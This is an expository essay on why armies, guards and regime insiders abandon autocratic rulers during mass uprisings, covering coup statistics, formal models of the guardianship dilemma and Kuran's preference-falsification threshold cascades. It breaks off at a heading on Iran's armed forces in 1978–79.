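# When security forces and regime insiders abandon a ruler in a crisis

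## Why rulers depend on people who can refuse to obey

In the study of politics, defection means that people a ruler needs to stay in power stop obeying him. A general who keeps his tanks in barracks during an uprising has defected, and so has a private who goes home or a minister who resigns and joins the opposition. Scholars study defection mainly in autocracies, because a ruler who does not have to win a fair election can survive losing public support as long as enough armed people obey him.

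Svolik opens his argument in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* with a standard example, Romania in 1989. After nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara that December. Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist dictator, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the rioters, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers shot him and his wife. His offices and legal powers had not changed in those days, but he could not clear the streets once the army stopped carrying out his orders.

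### The people a ruler needs

Rulers divide coercion among several bodies. The police deal with crime and ordinary demonstrations. Intelligence services watch the opposition and, in many countries, the officer corps. A presidential guard protects the ruler and his capital and usually answers to him directly, outside the army's chain of command. Saddam Hussein's Special Republican Guard in Iraq was one such force. His younger son Qusay led it, and *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) describes how it was filled with kin and men from loyal tribes. Militias recruit civilian supporters. The regular army has the heaviest weapons and trains mostly for war against other states.

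Some researchers group all of these together as "security forces". Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, call that a mistake because the army has a special role as the last line of defence. A ruler who sends soldiers and tanks into the streets has already concluded that routine repression has failed.

A ruler also needs civilians. Ministers pass on his instructions and find the money to pay the troops, and party officials and governors run the country outside the capital. Bashar al-Asad, who became president of Syria in July 2000, had trained as an eye doctor, and his father began preparing him for office only after Bashar's elder brother died in a car accident. Bashar could not have governed alone, and his father had spent his last years assembling a group of old comrades-in-arms, business figures and officials of the ruling Baath Party who would support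 the succession. Svolik calls such a group the ruling coalition, meaning the people who support a dictator and together with him hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival.

Money and equipment do not guarantee the cooperation of the people who carry out a ruler's orders. An order to fire on a crowd passes from the ruler to a minister, a general, colonels, captains and finally a conscript with a rifle, and anyone below the ruler can delay, soften or ignore it. Chin and colleagues therefore separate the capability to repress from the willingness to do so. Many studies merge the two by treating a large army or military budget as a sign of a safe regime. The ruler also cannot meaningfully take a disobedient general to court. Svolik argues that dictatorships have no independent authority that could enforce a bargain between the ruler and his allies, and that both sides know violence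 may settle a quarrel between them.

### Guards strong enough to be dangerous

In July 1958 the Iraqi monarchy mobilised troops to support its ally, King Hussein of Jordan, who feared that a revolt in Lebanon would spread to his country. The troops instead marched on Baghdad, overthrew the monarchy and killed the king and the former regent. This is an example of a very old problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Forces strong enough to crush an uprising can also remove the ruler, but a ruler who keeps them weak to prevent this is vulnerable to everyone else. Even guards with no wish to rule can use their position to win concessions. The Honduran army gained complete control over its own budget and senior appointments after it brought Ramón Villeda Morales to power in the 1950s.

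*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) uses a small model to identify a gap in the usual argument that outside threats make the army more dangerous to a ruler because fear leads him to arm his generals. In the model, a ruler gives a general of skill θ a force of size m. Against an opponent of strength x, the general wins with probability θm/(θm + x). If he stays loyal, he must defeat the threat facing the regime, of strength T, to keep the benefits b that the ruler allows him. If he attempts a coup, he pays a cost c and must beat the ruler's own defences, of strength 1, and then face the same threat T himself. The prize is worth 1.

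Write P for his chance of beating the palace and Q for his chance of beating the outside threat. Loyalty is then worth bQ to him and a coup is worth PQ − c, so he rebels only if

Q(P − b) > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that θ = 1, m = 4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, which makes P equal to 0.8. Against a weak threat of T = 1, Q is also 0.8 and the left side is 0.24, so a coup is worthwhile. Against a strong threat of T = 16, Q falls to 0.2 and the left side to 0.06, so the general stays loyal because he would probably lose power soon after seizing it. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always find a mix of rewards and restrictions that keeps the army loyal, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. The risk of a coup returns when the general understands the threat better than the ruler does. A ruler who equips his army for a large rebellion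 and then faces a small one may have given the general the means to overthrow him.

The general in this model fights either for the ruler or against him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a third possibility: the army can decline to fight the uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers may have little reason to save the ruler even if none of them wants his job. In Paine's account, such an army stays loyal only when the opposition movement is radical enough to threaten the existence of the whole regime elite. This makes the earlier result much less reassuring for rulers, because a threat large enough to deter a general from seizing power may also persuade him to wait for the new government.

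Rulers try to manage these risks through coup-proofing, measures that make it harder for their own forces to seize power. The two most common are counterbalancing, which means setting up rival armed organisations that can check one another, and filling senior posts with relatives, members of the ruler's own ethnic or religious group, or others who would lose a great deal if he fell.

### How autocrats lose power

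Insiders can remove a ruler in a coup, or an uprising can overwhelm his forces. An uprising can also succeed because the people who might have stopped it no longer obey him, as in Romania. Researchers who count the falls of autocrats separate coups from uprisings reasonably well, but this mixed case fits neither category well.

The best-known count, by Svolik, covers every authoritarian leader who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. It excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions. Of the 303 leaders whose manner of exit he could establish, insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed another 20, and foreign intervention ended the rule of the remaining 16. Croissant and colleagues instead report shares of all exits, including peaceful ones. In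 *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and examined change over time. They use "revolt" for exits through mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots.

| Count | Period | Leaders counted | Lost power to a coup | Lost power to mass protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | 1946–2008 | 303 nonconstitutional exits | 68% | 11%, plus 10% who left under public pressure to democratise |
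| Croissant and colleagues | 1950–2012 | All exits | About a third | 7% (nonviolent protest only) |
| Kendall-Taylor and Frantz | Cold War | All exits | Almost 50% in the 1960s and 1970s | 4% |
| Kendall-Taylor and Frantz | After the Cold War, to 2012 | All exits | Under 10% in the last decade | 12%; a quarter in 2010–12 |

The gap between 68 percent and a third is mostly due to what each count leaves out. Croissant, in the BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame*, counts 663 exits of every kind from 1946 to 2008, of which 259 came through term limits, voluntary resignations, lost elections or the end of an interim term. Svolik's 205 coups are 31 percent of the larger total of 663. Insiders have been the greatest danger to autocrats since 1945, but many autocrats left office without anyone forcing them out.

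The trend over time is harder to dismiss. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz link coups becoming rarer to the Western practice of suspending aid after a coup and to the decline of military regimes, which fell from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10 percent by 2014. They think social media has almost certainly helped revolts by making it easier for people to show their discontent and find one another. The figure of a quarter for 2010–12 covers only three years, a period that includes the Arab uprisings, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

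All of these figures are about leaders, and a leader can fall while his regime survives. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, distinguish between cases in which someone from the same leadership group takes over and cases in which democrats or new autocrats replace the whole group. Diendan's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* reports that 44 regimes fell between 2000 and 2017, 19 of them through elections and ten through protests, although many of those elections followed mass protest campaigns. Chin and colleagues, by contrast, call mass uprisings the most common way of toppling dictatorships today.

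None of these counts gives a share for the mixed case, and Egypt in 2011 shows why one would be hard to produce. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz list President Hosni Mubarak among the dictators whom protests unseated, while Croissant and colleagues code the same event as a military coup. Both are accurate, since the crowds moved the army to act and the army then removed him. Official explanations can also be misleading. Erich Honecker cited poor health when he stepped down as leader of East Germany in October 1989, but his colleagues had pressed him to go because they feared his hard line against the protests would bring them all down. Svolik defines a coup as forced removal by any regime insider, military or not, so some of his 205 coups may well have involved protests too.

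Elected leaders who erode a democracy from within are a separate group, and they leave office in other ways. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) found 27 such cases in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office before completing a transition to authoritarian rule, most often because of a lost election or a term limit. Protests outside election periods seldom removed these leaders directly, though Ukraine in 2014 is an exception.

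### The endgame

Most insiders in most autocracies never have to show whether they are loyal to the ruler. Major nonviolent uprisings occur in fewer than 4 percent of the years that countries spend under autocratic rule, according to Chin and colleagues, and nearly 60 percent of autocratic regimes have never faced one. In quiet times, an officer who despises the president can keep his opinions to himself and behave just as a loyal officer does, saluting, drawing his salary and training for war.

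Croissant and colleagues use the term "dictator's endgame" for a crisis in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demands a change of regime, or at least the ruler's resignation, and neither concessions nor the police and other internal security forces can stop the demonstrations. The ruler wants to stay, and to survive he now needs the army to use or threaten force, though even that may not be enough. To find such cases, they began with 79 largely nonviolent campaigns against autocrats between 1946 and 2014 and kept the 40 that had met with at least medium-scale repression, on the assumption that a ruler calls for troops only after the police have tried and failed. This rule is sensible, but it would exclude a ruler whose police deserted at the start, before any crackdown. Of the 40 endgames, 32 came after 1980, and in 31 of the 40 the ruler was gone within a year.

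In the endgame, officers can put off choosing a side only until the ruler orders them to act, because after that even inaction is a choice. Staying in the barracks means little in an ordinary month, but it probably ends the ruler's hold on power if he has called for the army's help. The South Korean army withheld its help in this way in 1960, as did the armies of Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1989. Opening fire is also a choice, and officers may have to answer for it under the next government.

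A crisis also changes the bargaining inside the regime. Senior officers can ask for political and economic favours that the ruler would have refused a month earlier. Insiders find it harder to coordinate, just when each most wants to know what the rest will do. The ruler has strong reasons to hold on, because almost half of the dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2012 went to prison, fled abroad, or were executed or assassinated, according to the BTI Blog.

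An army's decision to obey or refuse a ruler is public, but its reasons may not be. In December 1989, the Romanian army used force against the crowds, then within days refused to use any more. Its officers may have wanted Ceauşescu gone for years and seen their first safe opportunity. Or they may have been loyal enough until that week and changed their minds as the protests spread. An observer in Bucharest would have seen the same thing either way. Researchers who study defection therefore try to establish whether the disloyalty existed before the crisis and what determines whether it shows.

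## What counts as defection, and how often it happens

Estimates of how often disloyalty comes into the open depend on which acts researchers count. Some studies record only what the top generals decided, while others give a whole campaign a single yes or no for defection. Both kinds may miss a soldier who discreetly fires over the heads of a crowd.

### Ways of not obeying

Soldiers shirk when they remain in post and under command but carry out an order slowly, badly or not at all. If a president orders a battalion to clear a square full of unarmed protesters, for example, the soldiers might turn up late, aim high or report that their vehicles have broken down. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) treats shirking and desertion as the two main forms of defection. A shirker can later deny that he disobeyed, whereas public criticism is an open break with the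 ruler. A colonel who tells a television crew that the protesters are right has made that break even if he is still at his post and his men are still following orders.

A soldier deserts when he leaves the force without joining its opponents. He may go home, hide with relatives or cross a border. Side-switching means joining the opponents, as when a soldier takes his rifle to the rebels or a minister resigns to work for the opposition. In a war, side-switching hurts the ruler much more than desertion does, because it strengthens his enemy as well as weakening his own side.

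Individuals and small units can do all of these things without their generals. Researchers use "staying in barracks" to mean a decision by the high command to keep troops off the streets after the ruler has called for them. In *Staying Quartered*, Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham (2014) distinguish armies that do this from armies that plot, blackmail politicians or bargain with them. In their account, armies that stay in barracks disobey an order but do not use or threaten force, or seek office or influence.

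Croissant and colleagues define a loyalty shift as a military declining to use large-scale force when the dictator has ordered or requested it. They treat staying in barracks as the mildest form. A more active form is showing support for the opposition without taking power, as in Tunisia in early 2011, when soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles to take pictures with demonstrators. The loyalty shift becomes a coup when the military, with or without civilian allies, tries to remove the ruler and take power itself, even briefly.

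If generals let it be known in advance that they will not shoot, a ruler who believes them may never give the order, so nobody formally disobeys. A definition of defection that requires a refused order would miss these cases.

Mutiny differs from defection because mutineers openly and collectively disobey their own superiors, who may or may not be loyal to the ruler. Johnson (2021), in *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017*, recorded mutinies in every region of the world. More than a third were violent, though only 6 percent were associated with civilian deaths. Regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features were more likely to experience a mutiny than democracies or full autocracies. Soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages may be willing to defend the president once they are paid, so the number of mutinies does not measure how often soldiers defect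 from the ruler.

Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, sort the possibilities more simply. Soldiers ordered to suppress mass unrest can exit, by remaining in barracks or going into exile; resist, by fighting for the challenger or starting a coup; or stay loyal, by using force to defend the regime. This scheme groups coups with side-switching because both involve soldiers acting against the regime, whereas Croissant and colleagues group coups with staying in barracks because in both the military as an institution has abandoned the ruler. Shirking doesn't fit easily into Albrecht and Ohl's scheme, because a shirker has neither left nor fought back, but is not really defending the regime either.

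Albrecht and Ohl argue that generals, junior officers and ordinary soldiers have different interests and work under different constraints, so an army need not respond as one body. They use this to explain how well the armies of Bahrain, Yemen and Syria held together during the Arab uprisings. Croissant and colleagues assume instead that an army can normally act as a unit and that its top commanders have the most say in what it does, so they leave out desertions by individual soldiers and officers. In Syria in 2011, elite units attacked protesters on Asad's orders and a significant number of soldiers later deserted, but their dataset records the case only as repression.

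### Forty endgames

To identify the 40 endgames in that dataset, Croissant and colleagues started with NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), a collection of mass movements that the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and collaborators built. They took campaigns up to 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and demanded a change of regime or of fundamental institutions, and searched other sources for later ones. They then excluded campaigns that had met with little repression, checked that each remaining case was a true endgame, and classified the army's response.

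| Army's response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 (63%) | 5 (26%) |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 (87%) | 12 (80%) |
| Coup | 6 | 6 (100%) | 2 (33%) |

Armies abandoned the ruler in 21 of the 40 cases. Eleven of the 15 loyalty shifts came between 1982 and 1998, when dictatorships were falling on several continents. But in the eight endgames from 2011 to 2014, only the Tunisian army shifted its loyalty.

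Rulers fell more often after loyalty shifts than after repression, but this does not show that the shifts brought them down. A protest large enough to paralyse the capital can make generals reluctant to shoot and also make the ruler likely to fall whatever they do. Generals may also abandon a ruler because they already expect him to lose. East Germany counts as a loyalty shift followed by the ruler's exit, but Honecker's own party colleagues pushed him out. Coups are linked to rulers' exits almost by definition, since the plotters aim to remove the ruler.

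The repression cases also make a poor comparison group. In 12 of them the army used force and the ruler fell anyway, most often because of pressure from inside the regime. Polish soldiers and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, and the Politburo soon removed the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. In Thailand, King Bhumibol intervened after soldiers fired on crowds in 1973 and again in 1992. In Venezuela in 1958, parts of the military attacked protesters, but discontented soldiers mutinied, and President Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled after losing the loyalty of much of his army. The table counts Venezuela as an exit after repression, although defection clearly mattered there.

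The sample is also small. If the 25 exits and nine survivals had been distributed at random among the 34 loyalty shifts and repressions, the loyalty shifts would have had at least as many exits as they did about one time in eight. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference in democratic transitions, which followed 12 of 15 loyalty shifts and five of 19 repressions. But a country with good prospects for democracy may also have an army that is less willing to shoot, and a simple comparison of outcomes cannot separate the effect of those prospects from the effect of the army's choice.

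### Iran in 1978 and Egypt in 2011

Croissant and colleagues classify Iran as a case of repression, although the shah's commanders declared the army neutral in February 1979. They do so because, for campaigns that lasted several years, they selected only the year in which the military made its initial decision. In Iran that was 1978, when the army used force against the protesters. The classification is defensible in a study of why the shah fell, since he had already gone into exile when his commanders declared neutrality, but it is misleading about whether his army defected.

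The rule can separate fairly similar cases, such as Iran and Romania. Romanian soldiers also fired on crowds before they stopped obeying Ceauşescu, but they made both decisions within one month, and Romania is coded as a loyalty shift. Reclassifying either country would not much change the difference in exit rates between loyalty shifts and repression. That difference is now 24 percentage points, and it would be 26 if Iran were coded as a loyalty shift or 21 if Romania were coded as repression.

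Studies classify Egypt differently because they define defection differently. Croissant and colleagues call the events of February 2011 a coup, because the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces pressed Mubarak to quit and then took power. Pion-Berlin and colleagues group Egypt with Serbia in 2000 and Tunisia, where the army disobeyed by staying in its quarters. Their study covers ten crises of this century, including some under elected governments, and finds disobedience in seven. Five of the ten are also in the endgame dataset. The two studies agree on Serbia, Tunisia, Bahrain and Iran in 2009, and disagree only on Egypt.

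The two groups of researchers disagree because they consider different moments. Pion-Berlin and colleagues consider whether the army carried out the order to repress. It did not, and the high command publicly promised not to use force against the Egyptian people. Croissant and colleagues consider what the generals did about the presidency. Egypt fits poorly in Pion-Berlin and colleagues' study of armies without political ambition, because its commanders ended up governing the country. The weakness in Croissant and colleagues' classification is that the promise not to shoot came before Mubarak's fall, so a strict focus on the army's initial reaction would make Egypt a loyalty shift that later turned into a coup.

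Chenoweth accepts both descriptions in *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*, an essay for openDemocracy. Egypt's army is the essay's example of full defection, in which an entire institution openly withdraws its cooperation and seeks to replace the ruler. Chenoweth writes that when security forces do this, it is essentially a coup. The label still affects the statistics. Counting Egypt as a loyalty shift would give that group 12 democratic transitions in 16 cases instead of 12 in 15, and would give anyone using the data to advise protesters one more example of an army that changed sides and kept power.

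### Do peaceful protests produce more defections?

Much of the case for winning over soldiers rests on work by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, recording each one at its peak year. It coded defection as yes or no, with yes meaning a large-scale, systematic breakdown in the security forces' execution of the regime's orders. Routine desertions by individuals and actions by civil servants did not count. Among campaigns that the regime met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success.

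Nepstad (2016), in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, reports a far larger figure from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 work, that civil resistance struggles are 46 times more likely to bring regime change if the military defects. The two figures measure different things, since the earlier one pools violent and nonviolent campaigns. Still, a range from four to 46 is a good reason not to treat either as a precise estimate of the effect of defection. Another problem is that the 2008 measure includes any defection up to the end of the campaign, so soldiers who abandon a regime in its last hours count as much as soldiers who refused orders while it might still have survived.

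Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on the probability of defection. They had expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, because unarmed protesters do not threaten soldiers' lives. A soldier who surrenders to armed rebels risks torture or death at their hands, as well as punishment by the regime if it catches him.

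Stephan and Chenoweth found defections in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore won without a large-scale breakdown in the security forces. The comparison leaves out failed campaigns, so it cannot show which method is more likely to make soldiers defect. Stephan and Chenoweth suggested that their measure had missed shifts among civilians and bureaucrats, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989, and acknowledged that yes-or-no variables lose a lot of detail.

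Some later summaries omitted this caution. The 2016 policy brief by Gates and colleagues stated flatly that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to lead to defection than violent ones. Two of its three authors have since co-written a more qualified account, *Disaggregating Defection*. In it, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) argue that the evidence looked mixed partly because earlier measures lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. Separating them, they found that nonviolent campaigns increased the likelihood of shirking, of open criticism of the regime or support for the opposition, and of withdrawn support for the regime. Nonviolent campaigns were also more likely to trigger large-scale loyalty shifts, while desertion and side-switching were more likely during violent campaigns.

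Dahl and colleagues explain this by how difficult or dangerous each kind of campaign makes it for the security forces to repress, fight or leave. A policeman who faces an unarmed crowd is usually in little physical danger. The order to hurt people weighs on him, but he can avoid carrying it out by doing nothing. A soldier fighting rebels may die even if he shirks, so he has a stronger reason to leave altogether, and an organised rebel army may give him somewhere to go.

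A single measure could hide such a pattern. Suppose that 30 of 100 nonviolent campaigns lead to shirking and another ten to desertion, while ten of 100 violent campaigns lead to shirking and another 30 to desertion. A yes-or-no variable would record defection in 40 campaigns in each group, so the protesters' methods would appear to make no difference. This probably does not fully explain Stephan and Chenoweth's result, because their variable already excluded small-scale desertion. But their result is still compatible with nonviolence having a real effect on some kinds of disobedience.

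Newer data should make these questions easier to test. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues 2026) introduced a dataset on the subject. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay 2022) describes an updated version of NAVCO that covers 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013. It records the behaviour of regime elites in every year of a campaign, while the 2008 study covered only the peak year. Yearly records can help show whether defections came before or after other changes in a long campaign, but they can't show the order of events in Romania, where the army changed course within a single month. Shirking is even harder to count, whatever the interval, because soldiers who shirk have good reason to make it look like confusion or bad luck.

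## Hidden disloyalty and how it comes into the open

A soldier who pretends that his truck has broken down is hiding an act of disobedience. He may also have hidden his opinion of the regime for years, and so may his colonel and the minister above them. The economist Timur Kuran based the best-known theory of sudden revolutions on such hidden opinions. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he asked why revolutions that look inevitable in hindsight surprised almost everyone, including their leaders.

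Iran was his main example. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah left the country, the CIA studied Iran and judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the movement against the shah, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would put it down. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April, but he returned to Iran in February.

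### Private and public preferences

Kuran defines a person's private preference as the position he would take in a secret ballot, and his public preference as the position he conveys to others. A person engages in preference falsification when the two differ.

In the model, everyone except the two sides' leaders chooses whether to support the government or the opposition in public. The choice depends partly on how others will treat them, since people reward those who join a strong side and shun or punish those who join a weak one. It also depends on integrity, since most people dislike professing what they do not believe, though Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that how strongly they dislike it varies from person to person. The model leaves out whatever someone would gain from a change of regime, because one ordinary person's choice has almost no effect on whether the regime falls.

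Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 if he fully backs the government to 1 if he fully backs the opposition. Let S be the share of the population that he expects to side openly with the opposition. Supporting the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) to him, and supporting the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x). The functions f and F give the payoffs from other people, which grow with the size of the side he joins. N gives the payoff from integrity, which grows as his public position gets closer to his private one. He sides with the opposition when

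F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Suppose each function equals the number in its brackets. The condition then reduces to S > 1 − x. A person with a private preference of 0.8 joins the opposition once he expects about 20 percent of the population to be in it, while a person at 0.3 waits until he expects about 70 percent. These percentages are their thresholds, an idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), who defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join first.

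A threshold can fall for two reasons. If the person at 0.8 becomes angrier and moves to 0.9, his threshold drops from 20 percent to 10. It also drops to 10 if his opinion stays the same but the payoff for loyalty falls by 0.2, perhaps because the secret police have stopped watching him. An outsider sees the same behaviour in both cases.

### The ten-person example

In *Now Out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran showed how much can depend on one threshold. He imagined ten people with thresholds, in percent, of

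0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100.

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10 percent. Two others would join if it reached 20 percent, and everyone else would join only at higher levels, so opposition stays at 10 percent.

If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, she joins the first, which raises opposition to 20 percent and brings in the third person. Three opponents are enough to bring in the person whose threshold is 30, four are enough for the person at 40, and so on up to the person at 80. Opposition stops at 90 percent because the last person's threshold is 100, which could be met only if he had already joined.

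The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46. But the same change can also have very little effect. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the movement would have stopped at 20 percent, after the second person joined. Predicting the outcome would require nearly the whole list of thresholds, and knowing that most of the ten disliked the government would not be enough.

Granovetter had made a similar point with a group of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, all 100 people riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. For a cascade to reach everyone in a group of N people, more than L people must have thresholds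 of L or less, for every L from 0 to N − 1. Granovetter's altered group fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

Kuran's 1989 model also gives people different weights, which matters for soldiers because a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district. Suppose that the first of the ten people commands a garrison, so that his open opposition counts for 20 percent, and the other nine share the remaining 80 percent equally. Even with the original thresholds, his opposition now brings in the two people whose thresholds are 20 percent, and the movement grows to about 91 percent. Applying the model to soldiers strains Kuran's assumption that each person's influence is too small to affect the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for a lieutenant but not for a chief of staff who knows that the ruler may fall if he refuses an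 order.

### The argument applied to insiders

Kuran's theory is about whole societies. Applied to officers, ministers and officials, it supports an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. Before a crisis, many insiders are privately disloyal.
2. They hide it because exposure would cost them their careers, their freedom or their lives.
3. A crisis makes disloyalty less costly to show, compared with continued loyalty.
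4. The defections that follow therefore reveal disloyalty that was already there.

Tom Slee, in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), doubts that anyone can know whether insiders were disloyal before an uprising. He points out that a nation of secret dissidents looks the same as a nation of contented citizens until an uprising happens. If they looked different, concealment would no longer explain why the uprising was a surprise. He also cites the political theorist Xavier Marquez on Libya, where almost everyone in Tripoli seemed to support Muammar Gaddafi until he fell, and then almost everyone was against him. Marquez sees little point in asking how much "genuine" support Gaddafi had. In his view, a person's obedience results from everything acting on them at once, including threats, rewards, moral convictions and half-formed ideas about the future.

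This objection is right about many cases but too strong as a general rule. People sometimes leave evidence of their private views before a crisis, even if the government and most of the public miss it. *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall 2000) recounts that in the spring of 1989, six former senior members of the Romanian regime criticised Ceauşescu in a letter that became public. The letter is evidence of disloyalty among insiders, but only about six people. In late November, about a month before Ceauşescu's death, the party congress unanimously re-elected him, although Bulgaria's leaders had shown how to remove a ruler just over two weeks earlier by removing their own. The delegates may have hated Ceauşescu while each expected the others to applaud, or most of them may not yet have thought seriously about removing him. The vote is consistent with both possibilities.

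The claim that insiders hide disloyalty because showing it is dangerous is easier to defend. According to Gimelstein's (2013) summary of *Now Out of Never*, Kuran gave three reasons why most East Europeans submitted to communist rule: the state punished opponents, people had to show support in public, and they did not know how many others shared their dislike. But loyal people also keep quiet. When the shah founded the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join it. Kuran reports that many of them resented having to, but he relies on accounts written after the revolution. He concedes that people who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so only to avoid reprisals. The danger therefore makes hidden disloyalty possible, but it is not evidence of how much there was.

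Slee also doubts that a crisis makes dissent safer. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, and a government that ignores a small protest may attack a large one. His point applies even more strongly to soldiers, since armies usually punish refusal most severely in an emergency. However, Kuran's condition compares the payoffs of obeying and disobeying, so a soldier may stop obeying even though disobedience has become more dangerous, if obedience has become worse still. Kuran thinks something like this happened in Iran, where more and more government workers went on strike as the opposition grew, partly because they feared what it would do to the shah's supporters if it won.

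Even if many insiders were secretly disloyal before a crisis, many of those who defect during it may not have been among them. In the ten-person example, with the simple payoffs used earlier, the people with thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 have private preferences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. All three lean towards the government, but they join the opposition once it is large enough to be the safer side. They make up a third of the nine people who end up in opposition, and they are concealing their loyalty to the old government. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary regimes so often turn on their own supporters. The new rulers have good reason to suspect that some of these supporters would back the old government again.

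A crisis can also change what people want. An officer who has been content to guard an airfield for fifteen years may never have had reason to consider whether he would fire on students until a general orders him to. A ruler who promises reforms one week and sends tanks the next may lose the respect of people who sincerely supported him. Kuran's theory allows for such changes. He says that revolutionary leaders expose hidden discontent, persuade people to want a different order, and make it more rewarding to join the opposition. Persuasion can create disloyalty as well as uncover it. Kuran can therefore explain why revolutions come as a surprise without claiming that a crisis only reveals disloyalty that already existed.

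It is hard to tell from later accounts when people turned against a regime. After a revolution, Kuran argues, people exaggerate their part in it and claim to have lost faith in the old regime earlier than they did. Alexis de Tocqueville noticed Frenchmen of every background doing this after 1789, and relied almost entirely on documents written before the revolution, such as the minutes of provincial assemblies and confidential government files. Kuran adds that historians have a similar bias. Knowing that a regime fell, they notice the strikes and grievances that point towards its fall and overlook the years in which similar grievances led to nothing.

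### Kurzman's objection

The sociologist Charles Kurzman makes a more radical criticism, arguing that many Iranians in 1978 had no settled intentions to reveal. *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (Kurzman 2004) begins with another failed forecast, a secret CIA analysis from October 1978 concluding that the shah would stay on his throne for the foreseeable future. He fell about a hundred days later. Kurzman argues that Iranians predicted this no better than the CIA, and that all but a tiny minority found a revolution inconceivable until it occurred.

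Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, raises a general problem for theories of revolution. He argues that any explanation of a revolution implies that the people involved were in certain states of mind. An explanation based on preference falsification, for example, implies that they privately wanted one thing and deliberately showed another. Researchers can check such implications against what participants experienced at the time. If participants were mainly confused and unsure what they wanted, what others would do or what was possible, then understanding that experience may count against every available explanation.

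Some of Kurzman's evidence is compatible with Kuran's theory. A person can detest a ruler and still find his fall inconceivable, and Kuran's theory predicts widespread ignorance of this kind. Surprise is weak evidence for or against the theory, since a revolution would also surprise people if most of them had been loyal until a few weeks before. Kurzman's claim about intentions does weaken the theory, because the second person in the ten-person example knows that she will act when 10 percent of the others have acted and not before, while the Iranians Kurzman describes had no such number in mind.

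Macy and Evtushenko's simulations suggest how much of the theory can survive without it. They replace the fixed threshold with a probability. If T is a person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group already active, the chance that he is active in the next round is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where a smaller m means more erratic behaviour. With m = 0.2, one of the values they use, a person with a threshold of 20 has about a 12 percent chance of acting when only 10 percent of the group is active. Applied to Kuran's original ten people, this means that either of the two people waiting at 20 percent could start the movement on an impulse, and nobody's threshold has to fall first.

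In simulated groups of 100, a little of this randomness removed most of the extreme sensitivity that Granovetter had found and made the results more predictable. It also let movements start in groups where nobody was willing to go first. This helps defend Kuran against the objection that real people do not follow exact rules, but it weakens his suggestion that a trivial change in one person can decide a country's fate. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) reports other simulations, designed to test Kuran's model directly, that produced rare but sweeping cascades once the model had been refined. Simulations like these can show that a mechanism would work, but not that Iranian soldiers were concealing anything.

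### The Iranian armed forces, 1978–79

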